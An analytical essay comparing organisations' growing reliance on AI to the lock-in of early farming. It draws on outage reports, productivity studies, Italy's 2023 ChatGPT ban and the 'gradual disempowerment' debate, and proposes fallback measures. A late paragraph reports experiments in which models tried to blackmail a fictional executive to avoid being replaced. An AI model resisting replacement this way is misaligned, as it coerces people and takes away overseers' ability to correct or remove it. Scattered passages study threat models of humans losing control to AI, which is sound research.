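A hospital might be unable to give up AI even if all its doctors could still work without it, because it had taken on more patients than they could see by themselves. Farming communities were in a similar position once they had more people than wild food could feed. The other mechanisms that kept people farming may also have counterparts in the use of AI, though some fit much better than others.

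### More work than people could do alone

The nearest counterpart to foraging capacity is human-only capacity, the amount of work an organisation's present staff could do without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten caseworkers at a benefits office can clear 100 claims a week by themselves and 500 with AI, and that 500 new claims arrive each week. If the AI stops working, the backlog grows by 400 claims a week and reaches 1,600 after four weeks. If the AI then returns and overtime lets the office clear 550 a week, catching up takes another 32 weeks.

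Clearing all 500 claims a week by hand would take 50 caseworkers. If the office had laid off six of its ten because AI was doing most of the work, the remaining four would clear only 40 a week, or 8 per cent of them.

The harm depends on how many claims cannot wait. If H is human-only capacity, W is the work coming in and u is the urgent share of it, some urgent work goes undone when

uW > H

For the ten caseworkers, that happens when more than a fifth of claims are urgent. If a tenth are urgent, they can deal with all 50 and another 50 that aren't. If half are urgent, 150 urgent claims go undone every week.

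In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide. Staff went back to pen and paper, kept emergency care going and cancelled many other appointments. Restoring the systems took about four months. The attack had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that a large organisation can do without a technology it relies on, though less well, if it can postpone much of its work.

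Losing AI would be most like hunger where little of the work can be put off. A clinic that had used AI to read five times as many scans would miss some cancers without it. A supermarket chain whose planners could no longer schedule deliveries by hand might have food spoiling in warehouses while its shops ran out. In computer security, attackers determine how much work there is. If they use AI to probe a bank's systems a thousand times as often, the bank would still face all those attacks after giving up its own AI.

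Elsewhere, demand could shrink. Few people would suffer if a company sent fewer marketing emails or wrote shorter reports. Some work also exists only because other people use AI. If job applicants use AI to send five times as many applications, employers may need it to sort them. An employer that stopped using AI on its own would still receive all those applications, but if everyone lost AI at once, the number would fall back.

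Most people probably depend on AI much less than the caseworkers do. In a survey published in May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, which implies that without AI they would produce 50 to 71 per cent of their current output. They expected the multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027, which would lower that share to 40 per cent. METR suspects these answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew that earlier studies had found people overestimating how much AI helped them, gave the lowest answers of any group.

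### Code, power stations and closed counters

Unlike the benefits office, which can turn claims away, a software company has to maintain the code it has already written. By February 2026, Anthropic's AI tool Claude Code was writing about 4 per cent of the changes that programmers save on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to METR (2026). AI's total share must have been higher, because other AI tools write code too.

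Suppose one programmer can maintain 50,000 lines of code without AI, so a team of ten can maintain a program of 500,000 lines. With AI, the team adds another 500,000 lines a year. After two years the program has 1.5 million lines, and without AI the team could maintain only a third of it. The program would keep running, but errors and security holes would build up in the other two-thirds. The team would have to remove features that customers use or find 20 more programmers.

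There is little evidence yet of important software that people cannot maintain without AI. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* quotes a startup founder who realised during an outage that he had not typed any code for two months. The 90 per cent figure in the headline was his joke, and he may still have been able to program.

The risk is better documented for older software. In April 2020, a surge in unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's computer systems, and the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The code was still in use after most of the people who knew how to change it were gone. AI could create the same problem much faster, although it can also explain old code to people who have never seen it.

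Data centers commit their owners to AI less firmly than terraces and canals committed people to farming. The chips inside them become outdated within several years, so their owners soon have to decide again whether AI is worth the money, much as shifting cultivators had to decide again when a plot was exhausted. Power supplies last longer. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019. But unlike a terrace, which was useless to anyone who did not farm, that electricity could go to other customers if Microsoft no longer needed it.

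Organisations may lose more by dismantling the alternatives to AI, as farmers did when they cleared woodland. A bank that closes its branches because an AI assistant answers questions has nowhere to send customers when the assistant fails. Reopening the branches would take premises and trained staff, even if every customer remembered how to use a branch. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems might write laws so complex that people would need AI to follow them. That would make reliance on AI harder to reverse, but it is still a prediction.

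### What happened when AI was unavailable

Outages of AI services have been frequent but short. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records a 78-minute disruption on 28 April. During an outage on 15 April, programmers already logged in to Claude Code could keep using it while others were locked out, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026).

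During an outage of Claude in 2025, some programmers switched to Chinese models such as Qwen rather than going back to working by hand. Switching was harder on 3 September 2026, when Claude, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT all had problems within about two hours of one another. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone. Nobody had established a common cause when CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* appeared, and the timing may have been a coincidence. Whether or not the outages shared a cause, the effect was much the same for a company that relied on one of these services and kept another in reserve.

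These outages are poor tests of whether people could give up AI, because the easiest response to an outage of an hour or two is to wait. A study that METR began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, came closer to a real test. It followed a smaller METR study from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over a task when they could use AI. In the larger study, the programmers listed work they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task.

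By February 2026, METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because more programmers were declining to take part if they had to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

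The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The participants had a median of ten years' experience, so they were unwilling rather than unable to work without AI. Among those who had also been in the first study, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. On the central estimate, they would need about 22 per cent more time without it. The true figure is probably higher, because the people and tasks missing from the study were likely those AI helped most. As more people refuse to work without AI, it will become harder to measure how well they work without it.

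### Italy's ban in 2023

An earlier and longer test took place in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block about four weeks later. ChatGPT was then only five months old, so not many people could have come to depend on it heavily.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Experienced programmers in Italy produced about as much overall as before, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing errors. Less experienced programmers produced more. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian output fell by about half for two working days. The later version replaces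 that result, so the early figure should not count as evidence of dependence.

That comparison covered only four working days on each side of the ban. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Less experienced programmers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short to capture the effects because writing software involves repeated rounds of design, testing and feedback.

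Even the larger estimate is small, but it is an average over everyone, including people who never used ChatGPT. If a third of the programmers had been using it, the fall among them would have been about 19 per cent. Programmers could also use GitHub Copilot, another AI tool, throughout the ban. The Italian evidence suggests that people can give up AI easily at an early stage, as Lenton and Scheffer argue was true of farming, but it is too old to show whether they still can.

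### Why one firm or state may not stop alone

During the ban, Italians could still reach ChatGPT through private networks that hid their location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that use of these networks rose. The ban also had critics at home and abroad. Jeremy Bertomeu, who studied its effects on Italian businesses, complained in WashU (2023) that regulators had acted without carefully weighing the costs and benefits. Evasion and criticism would both have grown if Italy had kept the ban for years while its neighbours continued to use AI.

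Suppose ten firms prepare tax returns, AI has cut the cost of each return from $100 to $40, and competition has brought the price down to $50. A firm that gives up AI loses $50 on every return, and if it raises its price to cover the cost, most of its customers leave. If all ten firms gave up AI and charged $110, each would still make $10 per return. But any firm that secretly went back to AI could then make $70 per return, so somebody would need to enforce the agreement.

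A household that tried to share food while living among property owners faced much the same problem. A few firms might survive by serving people who will pay extra for human work. Like a small group of foragers surrounded by farmers, these firms would last only if they gained people faster than they lost them to their neighbours.

A government can stop every firm in its territory from relying on AI, but it also competes with other governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries relying on people for defence and economic planning could fall behind those that hand more of this work to AI. If only some countries held back, the most powerful economies might eventually be those where people had the least influence. This is the competitive ratchet that Richerson and colleagues describe, on a larger scale. It is strongest where AI gives a decisive advantage, as it might in war, and weaker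 in areas such as primary education, where keeping human teachers would not expose a country to invasion.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize it. They say economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. A government that relies on workers' taxes has reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that depends on human soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey.

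If AI did most of this work, Kulveit and colleagues argue, people would lose much of that influence. They point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, people would lose most of their bargaining power as workers and much of their spending power as consumers.

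In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that people would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital, who could have AI invest it for them. Governments could tax AI systems that did earn wages. Davidson expects this to make a few people extremely powerful, which is a serious danger but a different one from everyone losing power.

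In *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answers that ownership depends on a state willing to protect it. A co-author adds that someone who loses their savings can survive if they can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may not. Kulveit also compares future owners to British monarchs, who have no say over the taxes officials still collect in their name. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose power through quiet drift, since Charles I lost a war and was executed. The British monarchy shows that formal power can become empty, but it is weak evidence that this would happen without a fight.

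Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI could make existing harms worse. For example, companies already profit from addictive entertainment, and AI could produce more of it and make it harder to resist. Davidson replies that people would still decide what to consume, and that those who chose badly would visibly do worse, so others would not copy them. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want. Both effects exist today, and neither side offers a way to measure which would be stronger.

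According to this argument, losses in one area could also spread to others. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to help could also backfire. If a government taxed AI and supported people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises this part of the argument for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people who saw themselves losing influence would organise, strike, vote and perhaps fight, which might slow, split or reverse the process. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as likely by default. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that AI-run police and surveillance could make protest much less effective.

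The paper concludes that these losses could together leave people unable to obtain resources or change what happens to them, perhaps permanently. Davidson doubts that this could happen to everyone unless AI systems also pursued their own aims. He argues that a few dozen people control the leading companies and governments, and that trustworthy AI advisers could warn them in time to make a deal. A co-author of the paper replies that people often cannot agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, even when they would all benefit. Some might also accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, which would push their rivals to do the same.

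Davidson also tried to make the best case for the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, about 20 AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and many people come to believe that handing control to AI is good. Still, the argument is more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence than of how everybody could.

Early states needed farmers, which helped to hold people in farming but also gave them leverage, because a ruler whose farmers fled lost his grain. A government that could run on AI would have less reason to stop people from leaving or to listen to those who stayed.

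### Where AI differs from farming

| | Farming | AI in 2026 | Effect on going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Thousands of years | A few years for most users | Most adults remember working without AI |
| Number of people | Grew many times over | Need not change | Giving up AI need not leave more people than food |
| Suppliers | Each village could save its own seed | A few companies run most of the leading models | One failure can affect millions of people, but a few companies are easier to regulate |
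| Foresight | The first farmers could not have known the long-run effects | People can study the risks in advance | Organisations can prepare a fallback |
| Speed | Spread across Europe at about 1 km a year | Hundreds of millions of people within three years | Less time to notice what is disappearing |
| Behaviour | Crops and herds could not make plans | AI agents can | AI systems might act to prevent their own removal |

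The most important difference between farming and AI is in population. In a farming district with too little wild food for everyone, most people had been born because farming could feed a larger population, whereas most people who use AI were alive before it was in common use. If AI helped to feed or treat many more people over several generations, this difference would shrink and AI would become harder to give up.

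AI's short history is also a temporary advantage, because the people who have worked without it will retire. A programmer who was 25 when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will turn 65 in 2062, and after that few people still at work will have had a career without AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its launch, so much of the world's workforce could lose its workers with pre-AI experience at about the same time. Farming reached different regions thousands of years apart, so people who had lost foraging skills could have relearned them from foragers nearby.

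Relying on a few suppliers also makes a sudden loss more likely. A village's harvest could fail, but no company could cut off wheat to every village at once, as an AI company could cut off its users. Downloadable models offer some protection, since people with a copy and enough computing power can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. They are a little like saved seed, except that they need chips and electricity to run.

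Predictions about AI can increase people's dependence on it as well as reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task may stop investing in the skill before AI can do the work. The prediction could then contribute to the loss of the skill. Jedlička expects predictions to provoke resistance too, and thinks fear of powerful AI may disrupt society before the AI itself does. Neolithic farmers had no comparable forecasts, so their history is a poor guide to which reaction will be stronger.

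The possibility that AI systems might act for themselves has no close parallel in farming. Wheat depended on people to sow it but could not act to make them continue. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But an organisation that wanted to stop using AI might need AI agents to carry out part of the change, and could not assume that they would cooperate.

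### Keeping a way back and paying for it

Organisations can prepare in several ways to work without AI. The table applies some of them to the benefits office, which clears 500 claims a week with AI and 100 without it.

| Measure | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI supplier | Carrying on if one supplier fails | Another contract and regular testing |
| Simpler software and written procedures | A basic service during an outage | Keeping two systems up to date |
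| One working day a month without AI | Practice, and a chance to find what is missing | 80 claims a month, about 4 per cent of output |
| Enough staff for urgent claims, if half are urgent | Dealing with all urgent claims in a long outage | 15 extra caseworkers |
| One office in five working without AI | Experienced staff who can teach the others | 16 per cent of the five offices' combined output |
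| A limit of 200 claims a week | Doing half the work by hand | Turning away 300 claims a week |

A second supplier is probably the cheapest of these, but it only replaces one AI with another. Switching to simpler software reduces reliance on AI a little more. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, suggests that a website whose AI search fails should switch to ordinary keyword search and tell users that some features are temporarily unavailable. This works for tasks that people could do tolerably well before AI, but it is less useful for tasks that nobody did before, because they have no older method to fall back on.

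Thoughtworks also suggests that firms check how much their programmers depend on AI, and treats a 50 per cent fall in speed during an AI outage as a possible warning sign. But if AI had doubled a team's speed, losing it would halve that speed even if nobody had lost any skill. A clearer warning sign would be a team working more slowly during an outage than it did before it had AI.

Regular drills would reveal this, along with practical problems such as lost passwords and missing forms. They would not provide enough staff for a long outage. One day a month may also be too little to keep difficult skills sharp, since the Polish doctors' results worsened even though they worked without AI far more often. Drills are also unsafe where people do much worse work without AI, unless they practise on simulated cases.

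Staged adoption means introducing AI in a few places first and expanding only once those places have shown that they can manage without it. It keeps some people working in the old way and allows a fair comparison between their work and work done with AI. It also delays the benefits of AI. If AI finds cancers that doctors miss, a hospital that waits two years to adopt it will miss some of them, and permanently keeping AI out of one hospital in five would be hard to justify to the patients there. A parking permit office could wait much more easily.

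Firms have little reason to pay for these measures if their competitors don't. Governments could share the cost or require the measures, as they require banks to hold reserves. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may do alone, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because people will try harder to get round them as the forbidden uses of AI become more valuable. The office could easily comply with a rule requiring human approval, for example, without anyone keeping the ability to decide a claim alone. If one of the ten caseworkers had to approve all 500 claims in a 40-hour week, each claim would get less than five minutes.
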